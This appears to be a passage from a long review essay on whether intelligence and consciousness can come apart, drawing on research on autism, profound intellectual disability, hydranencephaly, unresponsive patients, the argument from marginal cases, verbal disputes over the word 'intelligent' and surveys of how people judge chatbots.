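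Alexithymic people might have trouble naming their feelings because they have few to name, and there is some evidence for this. Autistic people are more likely than others to say that they feel no emotion, and in one study people who reported more alexithymia also showed weaker sweating responses. A brain-scan study linked poor emotional awareness in autistic people to low activity in the anterior insula, a region thought to help make feelings conscious. The researchers suggested that the body becomes aroused but the arousal does not fully reach awareness. If so, some autistic people may at times have a functional emotion that they barely feel.

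But the questionnaire suits people who can read it and reflect on their own reactions, so nearly all the participants had no language problems and a normal or high IQ. If some of them do feel less than other people, they are still intelligent. The results also don't show how common alexithymia is among people with little speech. Kinnaird and colleagues mention an earlier review that found more evidence of difficulty with emotional language among autistic people with good language and intelligence than among those with an intellectual disability.

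### Faces and bodies

People who can't describe their feelings may still show them, and researchers can also measure bodily responses. In 2018 Dominic Trevisan and colleagues combined studies of facial expression in autism. They found that autistic people used facial expressions less often and for less time than other people, and that their expressions were harder for observers to interpret but no less intense.

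Pain gives a more direct test because its cause is obvious. In 2004 Rami Nader and colleagues filmed children aged three to seven while a nurse took blood. The autistic children's faces showed clear signs of pain, at least as much as other children's did. Their parents' ratings did not match the reactions on film, so even people who know a child well can misjudge what the child feels. In a 1999 study by James Blair, autistic children, children with learning difficulties and typically developing children all sweated more when they looked at pictures of people in distress than when they looked at neutral pictures.

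The evidence from people with very little speech is more limited. Matthew Goodwin and colleagues reported in 2019 on 20 young autistic patients in a psychiatric unit, 17 of whom had little or no speech. Each wore a wristband that recorded heart activity, sweating and movement. A computer model used three minutes of these signals to predict, with some success, whether the patient would become aggressive towards someone in the next minute. Models fitted to each patient separately distinguished a period just before an outburst from an ordinary one about 84% of the time.

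This suggests that changes built up in the body before the outbursts, which other people might not see. It doesn't identify the emotion, since fear, anger, pain and excitement can all speed up the heart, and some of the warning came from movement. No wristband can measure a feeling directly, but this is also true for babies, and we don't usually conclude that a baby feels nothing because it can't talk.

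*Cognitive Explanations of Autism*, a chapter in a book on the ethics of autism, describes the "Intense World" theory that Henry Markram, Tania Rinaldi and Kamila Markram proposed in 2007. Contrary to the stereotype of indifference, the theory holds that autistic people experience sights, sounds and other sensations too strongly, and may withdraw to protect themselves. If someone covers their ears and turns away because a room is painfully loud, an observer who doesn't know the reason may think they are indifferent. Many autistic people recognise themselves in the theory, although its biological evidence came from rodents.

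### Awareness

The claim that severely autistic people lack consciousness has even less support. Doctors who suspect that a brain-injured patient is in a vegetative state look for signs of awareness, such as following a moving object with the eyes, reaching for something or obeying a simple instruction. Severely autistic people commonly do far more complex things. Some of the children in the Australian study tried to run away from their carers, which suggests that they were aware of their surroundings.

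The psychologist Uta Frith and others have made a more limited claim, that autistic people have difficulty combining details into a whole, and that this affects their sense of self as well as their view of other people. Some have concluded that we should be cautious about autistic people's accounts of their own experience. *Cognitive Explanations of Autism* replies that philosophers disagree about what a self is, so a disputed theory of the self is a poor reason to dismiss someone's testimony. Even if Frith is right, people who describe their experiences badly still have them.

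People who cannot describe their experience at all still have human brains, seek comfort and avoid pain, which is strong evidence that they are conscious.

### Tests of understanding other minds

Much of the belief that autistic people lack some essential human understanding comes from the Sally-Anne test, which is acted out with dolls. A doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. The experimenter then asks the child where Sally will look for it. To answer correctly, the child has to understand that Sally still believes the marble is in the basket.

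Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave this test to 61 children in 1985. Sixteen of the 20 autistic children wrongly pointed to the box. About 85% of the children in each of the other two groups, 27 typically developing preschoolers and 14 children with Down's syndrome, answered correctly. The autistic children had better language on average than the children with Down's syndrome, so the researchers concluded that they had a specific difficulty in attributing beliefs to others. Psychologists call the ability to do this a "theory of mind".

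Four of the 20 autistic children passed the Sally-Anne test, and many others pass when they are older. In 1995 Francesca Happé found that autistic children needed the vocabulary of a typical nine-year-old to have an even chance of passing, while other children needed that of a four-year-old. Language ability affects the result, as Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Jennifer Frymiare have stressed. Deaf children who learn to sign late often fail too, and few people would say that deafness makes a child unable to imagine other minds. A child may also have a sensible reason for giving the wrong answer, such as thinking that Sally knows Anne likes to play tricks.

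In 2019 Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau argued that many of the original findings had failed to replicate, that scores on different tests of theory of mind barely correlate, and that these scores do not reliably predict empathy or everyday social behaviour.

Language difficulties probably don't fully explain why autistic children do badly on false-belief tests. In 2007 Livia Colle and colleagues used a hiding game that needed no spoken instructions. Autistic children with little language still did badly when the game depended on understanding that someone held a false belief, while children who had a language impairment but were not autistic did well. The study was small, but larger reviews also find that autistic people score lower on average on tests of theory of mind. The evidence supports an average difficulty with some of these tests, but not the claim that autistic people don't know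 others have minds. The tests also don't measure what a child feels.

### Double empathy and its critics

The British sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, proposed in 2012 that autistic and non-autistic people each have trouble understanding the other, which he called the "double empathy problem". The usual tests measure only how well autistic people read others. In 2016, Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues tested the reverse by asking non-autistic viewers to work out from a person's reaction what had just happened to them. They found that viewers did worse when the person was autistic.

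Milton's proposal also implies that autistic people should understand one another better than they understand non-autistic people. In 2020 Catherine Crompton and colleagues had adults pass a story along a chain, each telling it to the next. Chains of autistic people kept as many details as chains of non-autistic people, and mixed chains lost more. But when Crompton and colleagues repeated the experiment with 311 people in a 2025 study, the three kinds of chain did about equally well. This result casts doubt on the idea that autistic people understand one another better, but it also counts against the idea that they communicate badly with everyone.

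Lucy Livingston and colleagues argued in 2024 that the double empathy problem hypothesis rests on a "precarious theoretical and evidence base", partly because its supporters had not defined empathy clearly, and warned that applying it too soon could harm autistic people. Bollen and van Grunsven (2025) reply in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis* that the older view, which places the deficit wholly in the autistic person, is no better supported. One review found 31 conceptions of empathy in autism research. Some standard empathy questionnaires may measure autism rather than empathy, because they treat ordinary non-autistic behaviour, such as making eye contact, as the sign of caring about someone.

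That is a fair criticism of the older research, but it doesn't make Milton's proposal true. Bollen and van Grunsven also argue that failures of understanding between autistic people need not count against the proposal, since autistic people grow up learning non-autistic ways of communicating. They may be right, but if successes support the proposal and failures don't count against it, it is very hard to test. The experiments also involved adults who could talk, so nobody knows how far the results apply to people who can't.

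### Intelligence tests and language

The most common intelligence tests, the Wechsler scales, include many tasks that require the person to follow spoken instructions or answer aloud. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the person looks at a pattern of shapes with a piece missing and chooses the piece that completes it. These puzzles can be very difficult, but they involve few words.

Michelle Dawson, an autistic researcher in Montreal, and her colleagues gave the Wechsler and Raven's tests to 38 autistic children in 2007. The children's average score was at the 26th percentile on the Wechsler test and the 56th on Raven's. A third of them scored in the range for intellectual disability on the Wechsler test, but only 5% did on Raven's. A comparison group of 24 non-autistic children scored about the same on both tests, and a smaller group of autistic adults showed a similar gap to the autistic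 children.

Sven Bölte and colleagues found a much smaller gap in 2009, in a sample of 48 autistic people, and only among those with a Wechsler IQ below 85. A 2016 study of 25 autistic children by Anne-Marie Nader and colleagues, including Dawson, used a newer Wechsler test and again found higher scores on Raven's than on the Wechsler. The size of the gap is uncertain, but it seems largest for the people most likely to be labelled as having an intellectual disability because of their Wechsler score.

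A higher score on Raven's does not prove that the lower score is wrong. Raven's tests one kind of reasoning, and a person may be good at patterns but unable to plan a meal or use money. Laurent Mottron, who worked with Dawson on the 2007 study, regards autism as a different form of intelligence that relies heavily on perception. But *Cognitive Explanations of Autism* points out that some autistic people do poorly on visual tasks too, so his description doesn't fit everyone.

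Most of the children in these studies could talk. Valérie Courchesne, Dawson and colleagues therefore tested 30 autistic children with little or no speech, aged six to twelve, at a Montreal school for autistic children with the greatest difficulties. None could complete the Wechsler test, and only six could complete any part of it. The researchers then gave them a version of Raven's for younger children, in which the child fits a movable piece into the gap. Twenty-six of the 30 completed it, and 17 of them scored between the 5th and 90th percentiles. The autistic children were also faster than typically developing children with similar Raven's scores at finding a simple shape hidden in a picture.

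The study, published in 2015, showed that children considered "untestable" may have been given an unsuitable test. A school that relied only on the Wechsler test would have learned almost nothing about what these children could do. But the study was a small pilot at one school. Four children could not complete the puzzle version either, and a score at the 5th percentile is still low. *Profound Concerns about “Profound Autism”* (Kapp, 2023) reviews research on people with minimal speech and concludes that they can communicate, especially with responsive partners, and need nonverbal tests to show their strengths.

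We can't assume that most people who cannot speak understand everything they hear. In a 2024 study, Yanru Chen and colleagues examined data on 1,579 autistic children and teenagers with minimal speech. As a group, they understood more language than they could produce, but only about a quarter understood language markedly better than they spoke it. Many severely autistic people have an intellectual disability, although nonverbal testing makes some of those diagnoses doubtful.

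### Facilitated communication

Messages produced through facilitated communication are not evidence of hidden ability. In this method, a helper supports a disabled person's hand or arm while the person points to letters or types. It spread quickly around 1990, when people who had never spoken seemed to produce fluent sentences and even poetry.

Researchers tested facilitated communication, in which a helper supports a disabled person's hand or arm while they type, by giving the two people different information. In a 1993 study by Douglas Wheeler and colleagues, 12 autistic people and their helpers looked at pictures, and neither person could see the other's. When both saw the same picture, the typed answer was sometimes right. When the pictures differed, nobody typed what the autistic person had seen, and some answers named the helper's picture. The helpers were sincere, but they were writing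 the messages themselves without realising it.

Other controlled tests gave the same result, and the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association advises against using the method. It also advises against the Rapid Prompting Method, in which the helper holds up a letter board, because the helper can still influence the answer through small movements or prompts. These methods have led to false accusations of abuse, and they put someone else's words in place of whatever the disabled person might have been able to communicate. When a person signs or uses picture cards or a speech device without a helper's guidance, we know who chose the message.

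To avoid a helper's influence, Vikram Jaswal and colleagues tested 31 non-speaking autistic teenagers and adults in 2024 on a tablet that they tapped without help. Letters lit up one after another, and participants responded faster when the letters spelled a sentence they had just heard than when the sequence was meaningless. Many seemed to know more about spelling than ordinary tests had shown. But all had practised with letter boards, so they may not be typical of non-speaking people, and anticipating the next letter of a sentence takes much less skill than composing a sentence. The experiment is a reason to test more people this way, but it cannot show that messages produced with a helper are the non-speaking person's own.

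## People who are conscious but score low on tests of intelligence

Intelligence tests underrate some people who don't speak, but other people really can do very little of what the tests measure. The families who look after them have no doubt that they feel pleasure and pain. The four-step argument concerns the reverse case, a machine that solves problems and feels nothing.

### Profound intellectual disability

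Psychiatrists used to define profound intellectual disability as an IQ below about 20 or 25. Ordinary tests can't accurately measure IQs that low, and since 2013 the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual has graded severity by everyday functioning instead. People in the profound range depend on others for nearly all their daily care. Some learn to sort objects by shape or colour, or to use a cup or a comb, and some understand simple instructions and gestures. Few can use symbols such as written words. Many also have physical or sensory disabilities, which make it harder to see what they can do.

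According to the manual, they show what they want and how they feel mostly without words, and they enjoy being with people they know well. In 2002 Lynn Breau and colleagues tested a checklist of nonverbal signs of pain, such as moaning or protecting part of the body, on children with severe intellectual disabilities who could not describe their pain. The children's scores on the checklist rose after surgery. Such behaviour is good evidence of feeling in anyone with a human brain, and a low IQ score hardly weakens that evidence.

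### Children born without most of the cortex

The evidence is more disputed when much of the brain is missing. In children with hydranencephaly, fluid replaces most of the cerebral hemispheres, including most of the cortex, but the brainstem, which lies between the hemispheres and the spinal cord, survives. Many neuroscientists consider the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, necessary for consciousness. In 1994 a medical task force gave hydranencephaly as an example of the vegetative state.

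In 1999 the neurologist Alan Shewmon and two colleagues reported that they had examined four such children in familiar surroundings and judged them all to be conscious. The children had musical preferences, responded to pain and could tell familiar people from strangers, according to *When does consciousness arise?* (2026).

In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), Merker reports reading more than 26,000 messages from an online support group for the families and spending a week with five of the families. The children, aged from ten months to five years, smiled and laughed at some things and cried or arched their backs at others. When an adult they knew played with them, they could go from smiling to giggling to great excitement. Some showed pleasure as they kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise or used a switch to start a favourite toy.

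Merker explains this with a theory of what consciousness is for. Breathing is normally automatic, but if something blocks the airway, the whole animal has to act, and it feels a powerful sense of suffocation. He proposes that consciousness combines information about an animal's surroundings, needs and possible actions, and that the upper brainstem can do this without a cortex. Rats that have lost their cortex can still swim, play, mate and raise young. On this theory, consciousness doesn't depend on sophisticated thinking and may have evolved long before it.

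In *Consciousness without cortex*, Aleman and Merker (2014) surveyed 108 parents and other carers. Of those who answered each question, 96% said the child felt pain and 91% said the child knew close family members, but only 27% said the child could make choices and 14% said the child used any words meaningfully. The carers were not simply claiming every ability they were asked about, since 91% said they had never seen the child touch or turn to a part of the body that hurt, and 74% said the child did not give hugs or kisses. Loving parents may still see abilities that are not there, and nobody checked the answers by examining the children. The carers also all came from support forums, one of which Aleman had founded.

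*Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (2021) objects that Merker recorded only impressions of a few children, without analysing images of their brains or testing their responses quantitatively. Brain images matter because most of these children keep some cortex. Merker points out that the remnants often include visual cortex and rarely include the part used for hearing, yet the children usually hear better than they see. That is a good reason to think that the brainstem does the hearing, but a weaker one to think that it produces the feelings, since the remnants can extend into the frontal lobes. Merker's best case on this point is a girl described by the neurologist Eduard Gamper in 1926. She smiled, although an autopsy found no brain tissue above the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain.

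Other critics question what the behaviour shows. Morin (2007), in *Consciousness is more than wakefulness*, observes that the behaviour does not seem to require reflective consciousness, the ability to think about oneself. That is probably true, but a baby can be in pain without reflecting on it. Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, makes the more serious objection that the brainstem is crucial for being awake but not sufficient for phenomenal consciousness.

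Doesburg and Ward (2007) find Merker's behavioural signs of consciousness somewhat vague, and doctors interpret similar behaviour differently. McAbee (2000) describes a five-year-old boy with hydranencephaly who slowly turned his head towards sounds, music and a needle, and who could smile, but the neurological examination found "no definite awareness of the environment". The unfamiliar setting may partly explain such findings, because many carers in the survey said the child went quiet or withdrew when strangers were present.

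Piccinini's *Consciousness in Children without Cerebral Cortex* includes a letter from an engineer whose granddaughter had hydranencephaly and learned to say two words before she died at four. The engineer asked how emotion could exist without consciousness. A functional emotion could, in principle, exist without it, so the girl's behaviour alone does not prove that she felt anything. But her smiles came from a human brainstem, which makes them better evidence of feeling than a smile from a machine built to imitate one. The case for consciousness in children with hydranencephaly is weaker than for people with profound disabilities who have a whole cortex, but it is far too strong to assume that these children feel nothing.

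### Patients who cannot respond

A person may also score zero on every test because they cannot move or speak. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned the brain of a 23-year-old woman who was still in a vegetative state five months after a head injury. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* (2024) reports that each request increased blood flow in particular brain regions, much as it did in healthy volunteers.

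Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, tested whether 353 adults with these disorders at six centres could follow instructions. At the bedside, 241 did not follow any spoken command. Brain scans or scalp recordings of electrical activity showed that 60 of the 241, about a quarter, were following instructions, such as to imagine opening and closing a hand.

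About half of those 60 (53%) had already shown some sign of awareness at the bedside. *Can she hear me?* (2026) gives a figure of up to one in four for patients diagnosed with a vegetative state, but Bodien and colleagues' percentages imply that about 28 of 140 patients in a coma or vegetative state responded, which is one in five. The rate ranged from 2% to 45% between centres, which had recruited different patients and used different tasks.

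The brain tests also missed many people. Of 112 patients who did follow commands at the bedside, only 38% passed. Someone who fails both kinds of test may therefore still be aware, so doctors should be slow to conclude that an unresponsive patient has no mind.

But the scans showed that the patients who passed had some intelligence as well as awareness, and had lacked a way to show either. They are therefore not examples of consciousness without intelligence. To imagine a movement on request, repeatedly over several minutes, a person needs to understand language, remember the task and concentrate.

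### What the reverse case proves

A woman with a profound intellectual disability who enjoys music shows that consciousness does not require high intelligence, but her case leaves open whether intelligence requires consciousness. Similarly, penguins show that a bird need not fly, but we need a different example, such as a bat, to show that something can fly without being a bird.

Roger Penrose can accept her case without changing his view, which allows for people who are aware without being very intelligent. Her case refutes only the claims that consciousness always brings high intelligence and that a low score is a sign of a missing inner life.

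It also does not show that consciousness can exist with no intelligence. A child who learns to start a toy with a switch has discovered what an action does, and would score above zero on a broad measure such as Legg and Hutter's. Perhaps every conscious creature has at least a little intelligence. Merker's theory gives some reason to expect this, since he thinks consciousness exists to help an animal choose what to do next.

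### The claim that consciousness and intelligence are independent

In *On the independence between phenomenal consciousness and computational intelligence*, Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras (2022) argue that consciousness and computational intelligence, by which they mean the ability to solve problems that a computer could solve, can each exist without the other. They are replying to Bertrand Russell, who argued that because thoughts and feelings cause our own behaviour, these probably cause similar behaviour in other people. They worry that if people reason this way about machines, a capable program will seem more conscious than a disabled person, and some people will think it deserves more rights.

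Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras use people with Down's syndrome, people with severe autism and people in a coma as their human examples. Many people in the first two groups are conscious and have low IQ scores, although such scores can mislead in autism. Coma is a poor example because a score of zero from a person who can't move does not show that the person has no intelligence. Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras themselves say that an IQ test sets only a lower limit on someone's intelligence. They also cite an article by Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini for the claim that comatose people are conscious, but the article discusses isolated "islands of awareness" as a possibility and does not establish that people in comas have them.

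The human examples don't refute Russell either, because he inferred consciousness from intelligent behaviour and did not claim that people who behave less intelligently are unconscious. If intelligent behaviour is evidence of consciousness, its absence must count slightly against consciousness, but other evidence can easily outweigh that, such as a human brain and a smile at a familiar voice in a child who would fail any IQ test.

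They also offer chess programs and the language model GPT-3 as examples of intelligence without consciousness. They acknowledge that the argument "depends on the assumption" that AI systems are not aware. They support the assumption with a scene from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a vast crowd of people act as the parts of a computer. The crowd could run any program, but it would feel nothing as a whole according to some theories, which hold that consciousness needs physical connections between the parts. Someone who thinks that the right organisation is enough for consciousness will reject those theories.

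Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras then restate their argument in terms of information. Two properties are independent if learning about one gives you no information about the other. They set the probability that a human is conscious at 1 and the probability that an AI system is conscious at 0, regardless of intelligence. Learning how intelligent a person or a machine is can't change either probability, so they conclude that consciousness and intelligence are independent in general.

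But once someone has fixed a probability at 1 or 0, no evidence can change it, so this result comes from the numbers they chose. It also doesn't hold for people and machines taken together. Suppose that 100 people and 100 machines take a test, that 80 of the people and 20 of the machines pass, and that all the people and none of the machines are conscious. A candidate picked at random has a 50% chance of being conscious, and one picked from those that passed has an 80% chance. Passing is therefore evidence of consciousness in the mixed group, although it is no evidence among the people alone or the machines alone. If the machines had done better than the people, passing would have been evidence against consciousness.

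Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras are more cautious in the published version, *Can Computational Intelligence Model Phenomenal Consciousness?* (2023). After a reviewer questioned the word "independent", they changed more than 20 statements and claimed only that computational intelligence cannot "model" phenomenal consciousness.

Neither version gives the ability view much support. Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras think that understanding requires experience, and that full human intelligence includes understanding and empathy. On their view, a machine that felt nothing could have computational intelligence but not full human intelligence, which is close to what Penrose believes.

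### The argument from marginal cases

The relation between consciousness and intelligence also affects how we should treat people. A being has moral standing if we should consider it for its own sake, not only because harming it would upset someone else. People often say that humans have a higher standing than animals because we can reason, talk or plan. Philosophers test this explanation with the argument from marginal cases. The name is old, and many people find it insulting to those it describes.

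1. If human beings have a higher standing than animals because of some mental ability, then only beings with that ability have the higher standing.
2. Whatever ability we choose, some human beings lack it or have no more of it than some animals do.
3. So some human beings lack the higher standing, or some animals share it, or it does not come from a mental ability.

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer made the argument famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). In his view, a being's interests count if it can suffer or enjoy things, and equal suffering counts equally whatever the sufferer's species or intelligence. A low IQ therefore does not make anyone's pain less important. But he thinks it is worse, other things being equal, to kill a being that is aware of itself over time and has hopes for its future. This implies that killing some people with profound disabilities is no worse in itself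 than killing some animals, and disabled people have protested against him for decades over this conclusion.

The American philosopher Jeff McMahan reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). He argues that how much a being loses by dying depends on how much good its future would contain and on how closely its mind connects it with that future. He thinks we owe equal respect to everyone above a certain level of mental capacity, so killing a genius is no worse than killing anyone else above that level. He holds that human beings whose capacities are no greater than a dog's fall below it, and that belonging to our species can't by itself raise them above it. He accepts that their relatives have special reasons to protect them, but doubts that these reasons apply to strangers. He concludes that we should treat animals much better and give up the belief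 that these human lives have a special sanctity.

The American philosopher Eva Kittay has a daughter, Sesha, who has a profound intellectual disability, does not speak and loves music. In a 2005 article, *At the Margins of Moral Personhood*, Kittay rejects the search for an ability that people must have to matter morally. A daughter has a claim on her parents because she is their daughter, whatever she can do. Kittay, who describes everyone as "some mother's child", thinks that relationships among human beings can give rise to moral claims in a similar way. These claims reach beyond the family, because parents can't look after a disabled child properly unless doctors, teachers and officials also recognise that the child matters.

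Kittay and Singer debated the question at a conference in New York in 2008. Singer pressed her to name a morally important difference between people with profound disabilities and animals with similar abilities. In an essay about the debate, Kittay replied that philosophers who use people like her daughter as examples have a duty to learn about them first and to admit what they don't know.

The medical evidence supports her on that, since some patients in Bodien and colleagues' study could understand things that their bedside behaviour gave no hint of. A philosopher who assumes that someone has the mind of a dog may be wrong. But better knowledge would only reduce the number of people the argument applies to. If even one person fitted McMahan's description, we would have to decide what we owed them.

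Kittay has to explain why relationships among humans create claims on everyone when relationships within a race or nation do not justify treating outsiders as inferior. She can answer that parents can put their own child first without thinking other children matter less. But this answer supports our duties to disabled people better than it supports the claim that animals count for less.

### What follows from the word "intelligent"

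Singer, McMahan and Kittay disagree about killing and about the importance of being human, but all three think pain matters whether or not the one who feels it is intelligent. If they are right, calling a machine intelligent or unintelligent does not settle whether it has moral standing, because that may depend on whether it can suffer.

A commenter on Piccinini's post suggests that phenomenal consciousness is enough to make a being a moral patient, one we can wrong, while access consciousness is necessary for being a moral agent, one responsible for what it does. On this proposal, a woman who can't follow an argument but can be hurt is a moral patient. A machine that reasoned well but felt nothing would meet one requirement for being a moral agent, though people could not wrong it by causing it pain.

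Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras warn that people who link consciousness to intelligence may neglect those who score low on intelligence tests, and they give the forced sterilisation of disabled Americans in the twentieth century as an example. But they also say that supporters of sterilisation saw disabled people as a burden on society. Separating consciousness from intelligence would not have countered that prejudice, because people can accept that someone feels pain and still treat them badly.

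Merker reports that when parents of a child with hydranencephaly ask for pain relief because the child is crying during a medical procedure, the staff are often surprised.

Intelligence still affects what we owe people, because it affects whether they can consent to an operation, how much blame they deserve for a mistake, and what will frighten them. A man who understands that he needs surgery may dread it for weeks, while a man who doesn't may be calm until a stranger puts a mask over his face. Both need an anaesthetic, but they need different kinds of help before the operation.

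## Whether the disagreement is about facts or about a word

Some of the disagreement about machines may be only about the word "intelligent". The American philosopher William James described a simpler dispute over words, about whether a man goes round a squirrel when he walks round a tree and the squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. James answered that he does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, and that he doesn't if it means passing in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. People who know how the man and the squirrel moved can disagree only about what the phrase means.

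Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal if it arises only because the parties disagree about what a word means, and partly verbal if they also disagree about something else. To tell which kind a dispute is, he suggests banning the word and its near-synonyms, then asking the parties to state something they still disagree about. Two people who argue over whether a man is a murderer can still argue, without that word, about whether he stabbed anyone. Astronomers who argued over whether Pluto is a planet already agreed about its size and orbit, so they would have had little left to discuss without the word "planet".

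### Doing without "intelligent"

The result of this test depends on who is arguing. Roger Penrose says that intelligence requires awareness, while Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI already has general intelligence. Suppose neither side may say "intelligent", "clever" or "smart". They can agree that a language model converses fluently and solves difficult problems. But Penrose would still hold that no program can establish everything human mathematicians can, which is a claim about what machines can do.

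Penrose would also deny that the model understands its own proofs, but "understand" is as ambiguous as "intelligent", so we should ban that word too. We can then ask whether the model can explain a proof, adapt it and find a gap in it, and separately whether it has any experience of seeing why the proof works. If Penrose held that nothing could do these things without the experience, he would be making a causal claim, which evidence could refute. If he accepted that a machine could do them and refused only to call it "understanding", that part of the dispute would be about the word.

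Susan Greenfield may disagree with the *Nature* argument less than she seems to. She was once willing to call unfeeling machines intelligent, and her later claim was about values, understanding and wisdom. Without those words, she would have to say what an unfeeling machine would get wrong. She might predict that it would give a grieving widow bad advice, or spend a fortune on a trivial goal without noticing it was trivial. Researchers could test both predictions. If the machine did well, she could still say it did not care about the widow, and her opponents could agree.

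Several questions remain for these parties once they give up the word:

- Can a system that feels nothing explain, adapt and apply ideas as well as a person who consciously grasps them?
- Do some tasks, such as choosing worthwhile goals or comforting people, require feeling?
- Does a particular machine work out its answers or retrieve them?
- Does it experience anything?
- If it does a person's work equally well but feels nothing, is anything of value missing?

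Experiments and inspection of the machine can help with the questions about performance and method. The question about experience is harder to restate without using the same terms. If two people disagree about whether mice are conscious and are not allowed to use the word "conscious", they will probably ask whether mice have experiences, which is the same question. Chalmers calls this a "bedrock" dispute, and thinks such a dispute can be real even though nobody can put it in more basic terms. The philosopher Daniel Dennett disagreed, arguing that once we know what a creature can detect, report and do, any further question about its consciousness is empty.

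It seems possible to state any factual disagreement about a machine's intelligence without using the word "intelligent". If two people agreed about what a machine could do, how it did it and what, if anything, it felt, they would probably have only the word left to disagree about. Edward Feser would object that real intelligence differs from an imitation as gold differs from fool's gold. But that difference can also be described without the word "gold", by giving each metal's density and the atoms it contains. Likewise, Feser can say that machines lack a grasp of abstract concepts, and his opponents can ask what that would prevent the machines from doing.

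Declan Smithies has a better case that some disagreement remains once the word is set aside. He holds that only a conscious being can be rational, and calling a belief rational partly means that someone ought to hold it, given the evidence. Chalmers thinks "ought" may be a bedrock term as well. Smithies and an opponent might therefore agree on how a machine works and that it has no experience, but still disagree about whether it ought to believe anything.

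### Why the choice of word still matters

A verbal dispute can have serious consequences. Chalmers gives the example of "torture", a word in which a philosopher can distinguish several senses. If the public decides that an interrogation method counts as torture, attitudes to it will change. He borrows the philosopher Charles Peirce's phrase "the ethics of terminology" for the question of what a word ought to mean, given the effects of how people use it.

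People use "intelligent" both to describe an ability and to praise whatever has it. Those who say that a program needed intelligence to find a proof are more likely to give the program some of the credit, while those who call the same work a calculation will probably credit the mathematicians who set it up.

The word "intelligent" also affects how people fear AI. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass people at every intellectual activity, including the design of better machines. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) traces the idea of superintelligence to this passage. A machine that could do what Good described would be just as dangerous if we called it something else. People may wrongly conclude that AI can't do much harm if they hear that it is "not really intelligent", or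 that it wants power if they hear that it is.

### What people attribute to chatbots

Ordinary people separate intelligence from experience when they judge AI. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 American adults to rate ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on 20 mental capacities. The average was 59 for capacities related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, and 12 for those related to experience, such as fear and happiness. When asked directly about consciousness, 43% gave the lowest possible rating.

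The participants also judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change their answers after seeing advice that they believed came from ChatGPT. It actually came from people who had done the task before, and was right about 62% of the time, no more often than the participants' own first answers. Participants who rated ChatGPT's intelligence more highly took the advice more often, while those who gave it higher ratings for experience were slightly less willing to take it. These are correlations, so they do not show that calling a system intelligent makes people trust it.

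Allison Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of descriptions more directly in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch either no video or a short one presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the models 4.6 on average for cognitive capacities and 1.75 for emotional ones. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings for both, and the researchers found the same effect among 604 new participants in August 2025.

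The descriptions had less effect on what people did. In the second experiment, participants answered factual questions with help from a fictitious model, and accepted about three-quarters of its answers whichever video they had seen. However, people who had watched the machine video accepted 57% of the answers that contradicted themselves, compared with 62% among all participants. Calling a system a machine may therefore make people a little more alert to its mistakes.

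For *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) surveyed 529 people, who rated ChatGPT above infants and animals for thinking but below both for experience. Stone also varied whether a news story described the models in human or computational terms. This made no difference to the ratings, perhaps because a news story is less persuasive than a video.

These results count against the claim that the everyday meaning of "intelligent" includes feeling, since people give ChatGPT fairly high marks for intelligence and very low marks for experience. But they also give some support to philosophers such as Smithies. When Allison Chen and colleagues grouped capacities by how people's ratings varied together, "knowing things" and "reasoning about things" fell in the cognitive group, while "having thoughts" and "holding beliefs" fell with the emotions. Many people seem willing to say that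 a chatbot knows things but reluctant to say that it believes them, though most philosophers think knowing something involves believing it. Ordinary usage may be too inconsistent to settle the matter, and even consistent usage would show only what people mean by the word.

### No single scale

People who agree on a definition of intelligence may still be unable to say whether a machine is more intelligent than a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but argue against giving it a single score. The score would depend on the weight given to each kind of task, and they think any choice of weights would be arbitrary because other, about equally reasonable weights could give a very different result.

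They don't think we can avoid this problem by using human beings as the standard. People are good at learning languages but have poor working memory and do arithmetic slowly. We also succeed only in a narrow range of surroundings, and would fail in the deep sea. A dolphin could judge us unintelligent because we can't navigate by echoes, just as we might judge a chess program unintelligent because it can't find its way to city hall.

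This argument rules out a precise universal ranking, but some comparisons remain possible. If one system did at least as well as another at every task and better at some, it would be more intelligent however we weighted the tasks. A human standard can also be useful even if it isn't neutral. Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be biased towards human abilities. Chalmers, in his reply to critics of his argument about superintelligence, answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. For example, a hospital choosing software to read X-rays has good reason to compare it with radiologists.

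### Strange intelligence and "savant" AI

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours, and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. It can be familiar in how it behaves, in how it works or in both. Turing's test requires familiar behaviour in conversation but allows strange workings. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, but an octopus, like us, still has to find food and a mate. AI has neither our biology nor our evolutionary history. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider it the strangest intelligence we have met.

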